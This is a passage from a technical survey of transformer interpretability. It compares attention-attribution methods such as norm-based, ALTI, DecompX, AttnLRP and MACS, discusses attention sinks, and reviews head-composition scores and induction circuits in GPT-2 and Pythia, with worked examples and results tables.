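Both sides of the dispute relied mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes. For a single transformer head, the equations already show what the weights leave out, because the head takes from position $j$ the vector $A_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using the length of this vector in place of the weight:

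$$\lVert A_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert x_j W_{OV}\rVert$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a token with transformed vector (0.3, 0.4) and 0.2 to a token with transformed vector (3, 4). The vectors have lengths 0.5 and 5, so the head moves a vector of length 0.4 from the first token and one of length 1.0 from the second. The second token gets a fifth of the attention but supplies 71% of the total length.

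In BERT, this happens systematically. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and compared attention weights with the lengths of the transformed vectors. For the separator token that marks the end of each paragraph, the rank correlation was −0.69. Heads that attended to it heavily tended to give it a short vector, and so moved little from it. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also moves less from common words, because their vectors tend to be shorter. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector and 0.06 with its attention weight.

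They also tested the correction against human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English word. In a German-to-English translation model, the best layer's weights gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, and the corrected weights gave 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs scored 28.4% and 21.0%.

### Adding the residual path and normalisation

A head may move a long vector and still change the residual stream very little if the vector already there is much longer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the calculation to the residual path and normalisation. Normalisation divides the stream vector by a number computed from the whole vector. If that number is treated as fixed, the calculation is linear, so the result splits exactly into one vector per source position.

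For each position, they compared the length of what came from other positions with the length of what came from the position itself. The share from other positions, averaged over layers and tokens, depends heavily on what the calculation includes:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors moved | 85.2% | 84.4% |
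| Weights, with half assigned to the residual path | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the actual residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The third row is rollout's assumption. The measured 18.8% corresponds to a residual weighting of roughly $\lambda = 0.2$, instead of rollout's one half. In the earlier three-token example, using this value would lower the third position's weight on the first token from 0.22 to 0.06. The share of that weight due to the product of the two maps, which represents attention to the results of earlier attention, would fall from 77% to 46%.

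The small share of content that each layer mixes in from other positions can add up. If a position kept 81% of its own content at each of BERT's 12 layers, it would have about 8% left at the end. Brunner and colleagues measured a similar share, 10.7%, but they used gradients, which are a different measure from vector lengths.

*GlobEnc* (2022) also accounted for the second normalisation in each BERT layer, which comes after the MLP, and multiplied the resulting tables across layers as rollout does. It reports that the two normalisations counteract each other, so including only one is misleading.

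Length still ignores direction. A long vector may point against the total and be mostly cancelled by others. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead measure how close each position's vector $T_i(x_j)$ is to the attention block's output $y_i$. Their method, ALTI, sums the absolute differences between the entries of the two vectors, a distance written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$:

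$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

For example, suppose three positions supply the vectors (4, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to an output of (3, 2). By length, the second vector matters more than the third. In ALTI, the vectors' distances from the output are 2, 7 and 3, and the output has size 5, so their contributions are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The zero isn't quite right either, because the output would be (5, 2) without the second vector, which cancels part of the other two, and ALTI cannot show this opposing effect.

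ALTI then multiplies its tables across layers. To test it, Ferrando and colleagues removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the average fall in the probability of BERT's original prediction. A larger fall means the method found tokens that mattered more:

| Method | Film sentences | IMDB reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
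| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI also multiplies tables, so much of rollout's poor performance must come from the numbers in them. A separate comparison on the film sentences supports this, since multiplying tables of vector lengths gave 0.134 and multiplying tables of Euclidean distances gave 0.300. Ferrando and colleagues also found that including the second normalisation, which *GlobEnc* emphasises, made almost no difference to ALTI.

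### Following the vectors through the MLPs

Multiplying tables reduces each vector to one number per layer, so information about its direction is gone before the next layer uses it. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the vectors. They write the stream at each position as a sum over input tokens, $x_i = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$, and send every part through the layer separately. The attention step for token $k$ is

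$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, x_{j\leftarrow k}\, W^h_{OV}$$

The same vectors therefore pass through one OV matrix after another, and a contribution disappears if a later head discards it.

The MLP is harder to split because its activation function is nonlinear. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through zero that gives the correct output for the current input. If the function turns an input of 4 into 3, the line has slope 0.75. If one token contributed 6 to that input and another contributed −2, their shares of the output are 4.5 and −1.5. The shares always add up to the function's actual output, but the slope depends on all the tokens together, and DecompX doesn't attribute changes in the slope to any of them.

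DecompX continues through the classifier and gives each token a positive or negative contribution to each class. Modarressi and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked tokens with a blank and averaged BERT's accuracy over different amounts of blanking. On sentences about films, average accuracy fell to 67.1% with GlobEnc's ranking, 57.7% with ALTI's and 40.8% with DecompX's. When they kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, accuracy fell just 2.64 points from 92.89%.

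Part of DecompX's advantage comes from including the classifier, which ties its scores to the class the model chose. Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX more than leaving out the MLPs, and ALTI never uses the classifier. But DecompX still beat GlobEnc with the classifier, MLPs and bias terms all left out, so following the vectors through the layers worked better than multiplying the layers' tables together.

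*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) presents Value Zeroing, a method that sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the layer's output changes at each position. The method doesn't require splitting the MLP, but Modarressi and colleagues object that it still needs rollout to combine the layers.

### Carrying a score back from the output

Relevance propagation starts with the score of one output, such as a class or a next token, and divides it among the inputs layer by layer. For a linear step $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

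$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

If a unit's value of 5 is the sum of inputs of 3 and 2, and its relevance is 10, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 4. The total relevance stays the same at every step where the rule holds exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies such methods by this conservation rule, which is a choice about how to divide credit, not a fact about the model.

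*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, combines relevance with attention maps. The method multiplies each attention weight's relevance by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that weight. It keeps only the positive results, averages them over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Unlike rollout, it therefore largely ignores heads that don't affect the chosen class and produces different explanations for different classes.

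AttnLRP, a 2024 method from Achtibat and colleagues, carries relevance back to the input embeddings without multiplying attention maps. Where a head multiplies its attention weights by values, AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the two. The half assigned to the weights continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for influencing where the head attended.

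### Attention sinks

In large language models, many heads give most of their attention to the first token, which is usually the main attention sink. BERT's separator token behaves similarly. The usual explanation, described in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when nothing in the text matches its query. If the sink's value vector is short, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to the stream. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) formalizes this argument for tasks where the model must respond only to a trigger.

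This explains why a sink is useful, but not how heads find it. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2, where the length of that token's vector also jumps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that extremely large activations appear within a single layer, then keep a stable direction in the layers that follow. If later heads use this direction to find the sink, then sinks are also a form of redirection, because what an early layer writes changes where later heads attend. But later heads attend to the sink because it is safe to attend to, rather than because it is salient.

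Attention sinks probably form in more than one way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified several components that produce the sink in GPT-2, and found that other models form sinks without one or another of them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker sinks in 11 model families. These sinks mostly arise in middle layers and may last for only some of the remaining layers. Ignoring the first token is therefore not enough to remove the effect.

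Sinks distort any method that adds or multiplies raw weights. Suppose a position gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink and 0.1 to itself in each of ten layers, and the heads move nothing from the sink, so none of the position's content comes from it. Rollout keeps $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ of the weight on the position at each layer, and after ten layers it assigns 99.7% to the sink. In left-to-right models, rollout shifts towards the first token even without sinks, but sinks make this much faster. They also affect models that attend in both directions.

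Scaling by vector length fixes most of this because the sink's vector is short. Deleting the sink from the map and rescaling the other weights would cause the opposite error, since the remaining 0.1 would become 1 and the head would look fully active. Blocking attention to the sink in the model itself has the same effect, because the softmax shifts the weight to other tokens and the head moves content it otherwise wouldn't. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* notes that removing sinks can severely damage models that write from left to right. Models that write by filling in blanks over repeated passes suffer little damage, and their sinks move from one pass to the next.

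### Tests on a large language model

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, argue that adding up every route through a deep model mostly accumulates noise from weak ones. Their alternative, MACS, looks only at direct attention from the position that is producing the next token. In each layer, it takes the largest weight $m_i$ that any head gives to input token $i$, and it multiplies these across layers:

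$$C_i = \prod_l \big(0.8\, m_i^l + 0.2\big)$$

The 0.2 prevents a single layer from reducing a token's score to zero. With three layers, a token that receives 0.5 in each scores 0.216, while one that receives 0.9, 0 and 0.6 scores 0.125, although both totals are 1.5. (MACS also spreads attention to already generated words over the input, but this hardly affected the results.)

Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions whose answers appeared in an accompanying passage. One score measures how highly a method ranked the answer's tokens within the passage, from 0 to 1. The other compares how much the model's response changed when they blocked attention to the highest-ranked tokens and to the lowest-ranked tokens:

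| Method | Ranking the answer | Blocking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

AtMan changes one token's attention scores at a time and measures the effect on the output. Rollout ranked the answer barely better than chance. The differences between MACS and AttnLRP are within the margins of error, but MACS slowed the model by 23% and AttnLRP by 53%.

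MACS multiplies only the weights between the same two positions in different layers. Its success shows that heads at many depths attend directly to the answer in a passage, usually before the model starts writing it, though this may not hold for a task that requires combining facts. Because MACS never follows content through an intermediate position, its success is not evidence that attention builds on earlier attention. The test also favours MACS, because it uses the best-scoring moment in each response and ranks only tokens in the passage, which leaves out the sink at the start of the prompt.

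Lan and colleagues did not test ALTI or DecompX, and Modarressi and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try DecompX on GPT-2. Scores from these experiments are not comparable because Ferrando and colleagues delete tokens, Modarressi and colleagues replace them with a blank, and Lan and colleagues block attention to them. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that an explanation means little unless its assumptions are stated with it.

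### The effect of holding the maps fixed

Like rollout, most of these methods take the attention maps as given. A small change to the input affects a head's output in two ways:

$$\delta h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\delta x_j\, W_{OV} + \sum_j \delta A_{ij}\; x_j\, W_{OV}$$

The first sum is the change in the content the head moves, and the second is the change in where it attends. GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX follow content through the existing attention weights, so they leave out the second sum. Jain and Wallace also left it out, because they held those weights fixed when computing gradients.

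Suppose a text mentions Rome and Paris, and a head attends to "Rome" because the question contains "Italy". DecompX gives credit to the tokens whose content is in the vector that the head moves from "Rome". If "Italy" affected only the query, it gets no credit for this step, even though replacing it with "France" would make the head attend to "Paris". A deletion test can detect the influence of "Italy" because the model recomputes its attention maps after the deletion. A method may therefore score badly on this test because it ignores how tokens change where heads attend, even if it traces the moved content perfectly.

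AttnLRP can give "Italy" some credit through the query. But it returns one number per input token, and that number combines the content the token supplied with the token's effect on where heads attended. It doesn't identify which earlier head moved information from "Italy" to the position where the later head formed its query, or which features of the query and key made them match.

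## Reading connections between heads from the weights

A head's weight matrices determine which directions of the residual stream it reads from and which it writes to. We can therefore find out whether a later head is able to respond to an earlier one by comparing what the earlier head writes with what the later head reads, without running the model on any text. The comparison also shows whether the response would change where the later head attends or what information it moves.

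Elhage and colleagues worked out how to read connections between heads from the weights of models that have attention layers but no MLPs, because the output of such a model can be written as a sum of contributions from separate routes through it.

### Expanding a two-layer model into paths

Let $h$ stand for a head in the first layer and $g$ for a head in the second. The second layer reads $X^1 = X^0 + \sum_h A^h X^0 W_{OV}^h$ and adds its own heads' outputs. Substituting one equation into the other gives

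$$X^2 = X^0 + \sum_h A^h X^0 W_{OV}^h + \sum_g A^g X^0 W_{OV}^g + \sum_{g,h} A^g A^h\, X^0\, W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$$

Each term is a path from the embeddings to the output. One path skips both layers, others go through a single head, and those in the last sum go through one head in each layer. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths. The model's final matrix is linear, so the score of each possible next token also splits into 169 parts.

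In the last sum, the later head moves content that the earlier head wrote. This is called V-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's values. Each term has the same form as the output of an ordinary head, with $A^gA^h$ as its attention map and $W_{OV}^hW_{OV}^g$ as its OV matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous position, the virtual head attends two positions back. They often saw heads that attend one position back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may serve this function instead.

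Virtual heads far outnumber ordinary ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 ordinary heads, 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. An ordinary head, with a single map and 64 dimensions, also has more capacity than it needs for a small job such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense. A model might therefore gain a lot from virtual heads, but only if the product of the two OV matrices preserves something useful.

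### Paths into the attention scores

The expansion above takes the second-layer map $A^g$ as given. To see what determines it, write $H = A^h X^0 W_{OV}^h$ for the output of one first-layer head and leave out the others. Before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the second-layer scores are

$$(X^0 + H)\,W_{QK}^g\,(X^0 + H)^{\top} = X^0 W_{QK}^g X^{0\top} + H\, W_{QK}^g X^{0\top} + X^0 W_{QK}^g H^{\top} + H\, W_{QK}^g H^{\top}$$

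The first term compares the original embeddings. The second term contains the earlier head's effect on the queries (Q-composition), and the third contains its effect on the keys (K-composition). The last term combines the two effects. Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that the normalised strength of this combined term cannot exceed that of either Q- or K-composition, so it does not need to be measured separately.

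V-composition is the multiplication reading of the claim, and Q- and K-composition are the redirection reading. Redirection can't be expressed as a product of attention maps. Suppose a second-layer head would score two positions at 0, giving each a weight of 0.5. If a first-layer head writes a vector to the second position that raises its score to 2.2, the weights become about 0.1 and 0.9. Flipping the sign of the first-layer head's OV matrix would leave its attention map unchanged but lower the score to -2.2, so the weights would be about 0.9 and 0.1. The second-layer head's weights therefore can't be calculated from the first-layer map alone.

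The best-known example of K-composition is the induction head, which uses the output of a previous-token head to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, counts ten kinds of term in the full two-layer expansion. Two bypass the second layer, and the other eight go through it, because its queries, keys and values can each come from either the embeddings or the first layer's output. Taylor cautions that the expansion isn't exact, since the softmax doesn't act on each term separately. The number of terms grows exponentially with depth, so the expansion is useful only if a few short paths account for most of the model's output.

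### Removing virtual heads by order

Elhage and colleagues tested whether virtual heads mattered in a small two-layer model. A virtual head has no activation of its own that an experimenter could set to zero, so they removed paths by length instead:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention map.
2. Run it again with the saved maps in place. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream instead. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, now reflects the direct path alone.
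3. Run it with the saved maps again, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The heads that produced them had read only the embeddings, so this run includes every path through one head. Save the new outputs.
4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which adds the paths through two heads.

The fall in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of paths of a given length. In this model, paths through single heads accounted for most of the fall, especially those through heads in the second layer. Paths through two heads contributed little.

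This is evidence against multiplication in one small model without MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models. It is not evidence against redirection. Like rollout, the procedure takes the attention maps as given, so it counts a second-layer head as a single-head path even if that head depends completely on K-composition. Elhage and colleagues note that a variant of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition.

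Separating the three kinds of connection also lets experimenters cut specific routes between heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses such cuts to find out which routes a two-layer model relies on to complete a sentence with the right name.

### The composition score

To find out which heads could work together, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score for every pair:

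$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ describes what the earlier head writes, $R$ describes what the later head reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The reading matrix depends on the kind of composition:

| Kind | What the earlier head changes | $R$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The later head's queries | $(W_{QK}^g)^{\top}$ | $(W_{OV}^h)^{\top}$ |
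| K-composition | The later head's keys | $W_{QK}^g$ | $(W_{OV}^h)^{\top}$ |
| V-composition | The content the later head moves | $(W_{OV}^g)^{\top}$ | $(W_{OV}^h)^{\top}$ |

(The OV matrices are transposed because the score treats vectors as columns, and the equations above treat them as rows.)

The K-composition score uses the whole QK matrix instead of the key weights alone. Wang explains that a key direction no query matches has no effect on attention, so it shouldn't add to the score.

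Wang also derives a formula that makes the score easier to interpret. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular input directions, perpendicular output directions and a strength for each. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of the writer's total squared strength in its output direction $\ell$, $p_k$ the share of the reader's in its input direction $k$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two directions. Then

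$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Suppose a head writes along one direction with strength 3 and along another with strength 1, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. A later head reads the first direction with strength 1 and an unrelated direction with strength 2, so its shares are 0.2 and 0.8. The heads have only the first direction in common, so $C^2 = 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and $C$ is about 0.42. If the later head's two strengths were swapped, $C$ would be about 0.85, although the heads would still have only that direction in common.

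The formula also gives the chance level. The squared cosines between a direction and any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so if the reader's directions are random relative to the writer's, each $\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$ averages $1/d$. Since the shares add up to 1, $C^2$ also averages $1/d$. For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

The score can range from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 only if both heads use the same single direction. Two heads that used the same 64 directions with equal strength would score 0.125, so a score of 0.1 can indicate a strong connection.

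### A correction to the first diagram

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues originally found only K-composition above chance. It connected one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, with several second-layer heads, all of which were induction heads. The other heads seemed to operate independently.

They later found that an error in their own software had distorted the diagram. The software reordered matrix products to save time, which is valid for some quantities, such as the trace, but not for the Frobenius norm. With

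$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

the product $MN$ is zero and has norm 0, but $NM$ equals $M$ and has norm 1, although both products have a trace of 0.

For K-composition, the faulty score measured how much the later head's query used the same directions that the earlier head had moved information into. This is distinctive of an induction head paired with a previous-token head, so the error made that pairing stand out and obscured other pairings. In the corrected diagram, the main connection is as strong as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model had more composition than the original account suggested. The error affected only this diagram, and the experiment with saved maps did not use the score.

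*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition scores in another two-layer model during training. In the later stages, scores fell between the induction heads and first-layer heads outside the induction circuit, so the connections became more selective.

### Looking inside noisy scores

The score is less informative in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 small, where earlier intervention experiments had identified heads that work together. Pairs known to be connected did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

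They therefore split each head's matrix into up to 64 components, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. Scoring these components separately worked much better. Their main example was a group of inhibition heads, which stop a later "mover" head from copying a name that has already appeared twice. (Head 8.6 means head 6 in layer 8, counting both from 0.) One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average in Q-composition with mover head 9.9. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, had two such outliers in V-composition with an inhibition head. The method found no outliers in K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, so that connection may be spread over many directions.

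To check that the outliers mattered, Merullo and colleagues deleted one component at a time and measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting an inhibition head's highest-scoring component generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though it had little effect for head 7.3. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. It fell to 0.04 when they kept only each head's strongest component. The direction a head writes to most strongly can therefore be almost irrelevant to a particular later head.

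The signal passed along these directions evidently identifies a position in a list of candidates rather than recording attention weights. When Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with different multiples of one component's output direction, the mover head avoided the first name in the sentence at one end of the range and the second name at the other, regardless of which name was repeated. Exchanging these signals between sentences removed 97.5% of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name, but made the model choose the other name in only 35% of cases, so other routes also contribute.

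Together, three of the components can indicate items in longer lists. In one task, the model read a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. With three objects, setting the three components according to the correct answer's place in the first list raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. With around nine or ten objects, the regions for different items became small and fragmented. This intervention requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a way to improve the model. The results do suggest that a connection with few dimensions limits how many items a later head can distinguish.

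Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, agree that directions with large strengths can dominate the composition score, but they solve the problem by ignoring strength. Their projection kernel takes the 64-dimensional space that the earlier head's output matrix can write to and the 64-dimensional space that the later head's query, key or value matrix reads. It then adds up the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between the two spaces:

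$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already used. If the spaces share some mutually perpendicular directions and their remaining directions are perpendicular to each other, the kernel equals the number of shared directions. In the earlier example, where the composition score was 0.42 or 0.85 depending on the strengths, the kernel is 1 in both cases. For random spaces of the same size in GPT-2 small, the kernel averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3 out of a possible 64.

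Over all pairs of heads, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the ones a researcher would want to investigate, the correlations are only between −0.25 and 0.19.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures using 36 heads with known roles, mostly from the name-prediction circuit. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads by each measure and scored how well the top of the ranking picked out these 36 heads, with 1 being perfect. Since the 36 are a quarter of all the heads, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25.

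| Measure | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

The composition score was little better than chance on average. The kernel also did better than the composition score on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But for V-composition in GPT-2 small, two general measures of similarity between matrices beat both, with scores of 0.409 and 0.428. A measure can score well on this test by finding heads that belong to a circuit, even if it doesn't pair them correctly. The kernel also missed some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads.

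The kernel highlighted head 4.7, which has no known role. This head reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. On actual text, it attends mostly to the current position. It looks like a relay, but the residual stream already carries earlier outputs forward, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open what the head adds.

### A map of every pair

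Wang used the original composition score on a much larger scale. The communication map covers seven models, from GPT-2 small to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and includes individual MLP neurons and the embedding matrices as well as heads. GPT-2 small alone has about 630 million possible connections, of which 28,512 are between heads (three kinds for each of 9,504 pairs).

Instead of comparing raw scores, Wang calculates how far each $C^2$ lies from its chance level of $1/d$, in standard deviations. The standard deviation has an exact formula that depends on the two heads' strengths. In a model with random weights, 2% to 3% of pairs lie more than two standard deviations above chance and about as many lie below. After training, averaging over the three kinds of composition, 70% to 89% of each model's head pairs lie outside this range:

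| Model | Q-composition: above / below chance | K-composition: above / below chance | V-composition: above / below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61% / 27% | 55% / 34% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 62% / 20% | 54% / 28% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 70% / 15% | 63% / 23% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48% / 33% | 40% / 39% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 65% / 16% | 50% / 27% | 21% / 63% |
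| Pythia-2.8B | 52% / 12% | 55% / 14% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50% / 10% | 84% / 4% | 31% / 50% |

When a pair of heads is below chance, the later head reads less of what the earlier one writes than it would if their directions were random. In Pythia-160m, after 1,000 training steps, 73% of pairs were above chance in Q-composition and 61% in K-composition, and none were below chance in either. Below-chance composition became common between steps 1,000 and 4,000, then continued to grow.

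In every model, most pairs of heads are above or close to chance in Q-composition, while at least half are below chance in V-composition. Training thus tends to favor connections that could let one head change where another attends over those that would multiply their attention patterns together. This fits what Elhage and colleagues found in their small model. But the 21% to 32% of pairs above chance in V-composition could still be important, since these percentages don't measure how much each pair contributes to the model's computation.

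Nearly half of GPT-2 small's pairs are above chance, so this also isn't enough to single out a connection. To select the exceptional ones, Wang compares each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, which leaves 1,051 of the 28,512. About 6% of pairs one layer apart have at least one selected connection, compared with 12% to 14% of pairs ten or eleven layers apart. We would expect the opposite if each layer mainly refined the work of the layer just before it.

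The selected connections include the induction circuit. Previous-token head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score with each of GPT-2 small's five main induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no outlying component in their example of this kind of connection. The results are compatible because a connection spread over many directions can raise the total score without producing an outlier.

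Wang then used an algorithm that divides a network into densely connected groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Wang then replaced the heads' variable outputs with their averages, which removes any information about the particular input:

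| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Copying advantage lost |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The other 25 heads in the group | 72.9% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads, matched by layer (median) | 1.9% |

The group was chosen from weights alone, so the 72.9% is good evidence that the scores contain information about function. GPT-2 medium provides stronger evidence, because freezing its five main induction heads removed only 4.7% of the copying advantage, while freezing the other 42 heads in their group removed 75.4%. The test is less informative in Pythia-2.8B, where the group contains 443 of 1,024 heads, and in GPT-Neo-125M, where freezing the same number of random heads removed 63.5% of the advantage.

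### Deleting two dimensions of the stream

Wang also looked for the directions the whole model uses most by adding up how strongly every head's query, key, value and output matrices, together with the embedding matrices, use each direction of the residual stream. Of the ten most used directions, Wang then picked the two with the most information about position relative to information about tokens. GPT-2 stores position in a weight matrix, but Pythia encodes it by rotating queries and keys, so Wang had to estimate Pythia's positional directions from activations.

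Deleting the two chosen directions, which are the columns of $V$, means replacing each stream vector $x$ with $x - VV^{\top}x$ at the input to every layer and before the final output. This removed 82% to 96% of the copying advantage in six models. Wang left out GPT-Neo-125M because deleting two random directions removed most of its advantage. The table compares deleting the chosen directions with deleting the two directions in which the middle layer's activations vary most. The second number in each cell is the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats. A rise of 1 means the model gives the correct next token, on average, about a third of its former probability.

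| Model | Wang's two directions | Two main directions of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the advantage and raised the loss by at most 0.2.

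For GPT-2, the result is fairly specific, since deleting Wang's directions removes about as much copying as the alternative but harms ordinary prediction much less. The result isn't specific for Pythia, whose loss rises by 8 or 9 nats. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so after the deletion Pythia can hardly predict text at all, and its failure to copy is unsurprising. Even in GPT-2, the deletion affects every head in every layer at once, so it shows that induction depends on these directions but not which heads use them to communicate.

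### Available channels and used channels

Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". What a head writes for a given text depends on its attention map and on the vectors at the positions it attends to, and the composition score includes neither. A head can have a high score with many later heads but send them almost nothing because it puts nearly all its attention on a sink. The score also counts every direction a head could write to, including those that real text rarely activates.

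A head can have high composition scores but little measured effect. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the strongest K-composition with all five induction heads, yet freezing it reduced the model's copying advantage by only 1.9%. Other heads can evidently supply what the induction heads need, and a score calculated for one pair of heads doesn't take such substitutes into account.

In newer models that rotate their queries and keys, the rotation depends on the distance between the two positions, so a head no longer has a single QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues regard this as a barrier to computing Q- and K-composition. Wang's formula leaves the rotation out, so the Pythia figures for both are approximate. Intermediate layers may also transform what an earlier head wrote before a later head reads it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) adjusts the score for these transformations and finds the strongest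 alignment several layers before the heads it studies, but it relies on interventions to show that the earlier heads have any effect.

An alternative is to rank connections on actual prompts, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does for GPT-2 small on the name-prediction task. Starting from a head that copies the name, it always found an inhibition head among the contributing earlier heads, with a median rank of fourth. Starting from an induction head, it found a previous-token head 98% of the time, also with a median rank of fourth. But a connection can be active without being related to the task. When the ranking included the first layer, two duplicate-token heads ranked at the top. They ranked equally high on comparison prompts with no repeated name, because they write something at every position.

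## Worked example: the two-layer induction circuit

Composition scores don't show what two connected heads compute, but the computation is simple enough to work out by hand for an induction head and the previous-token head it depends on.

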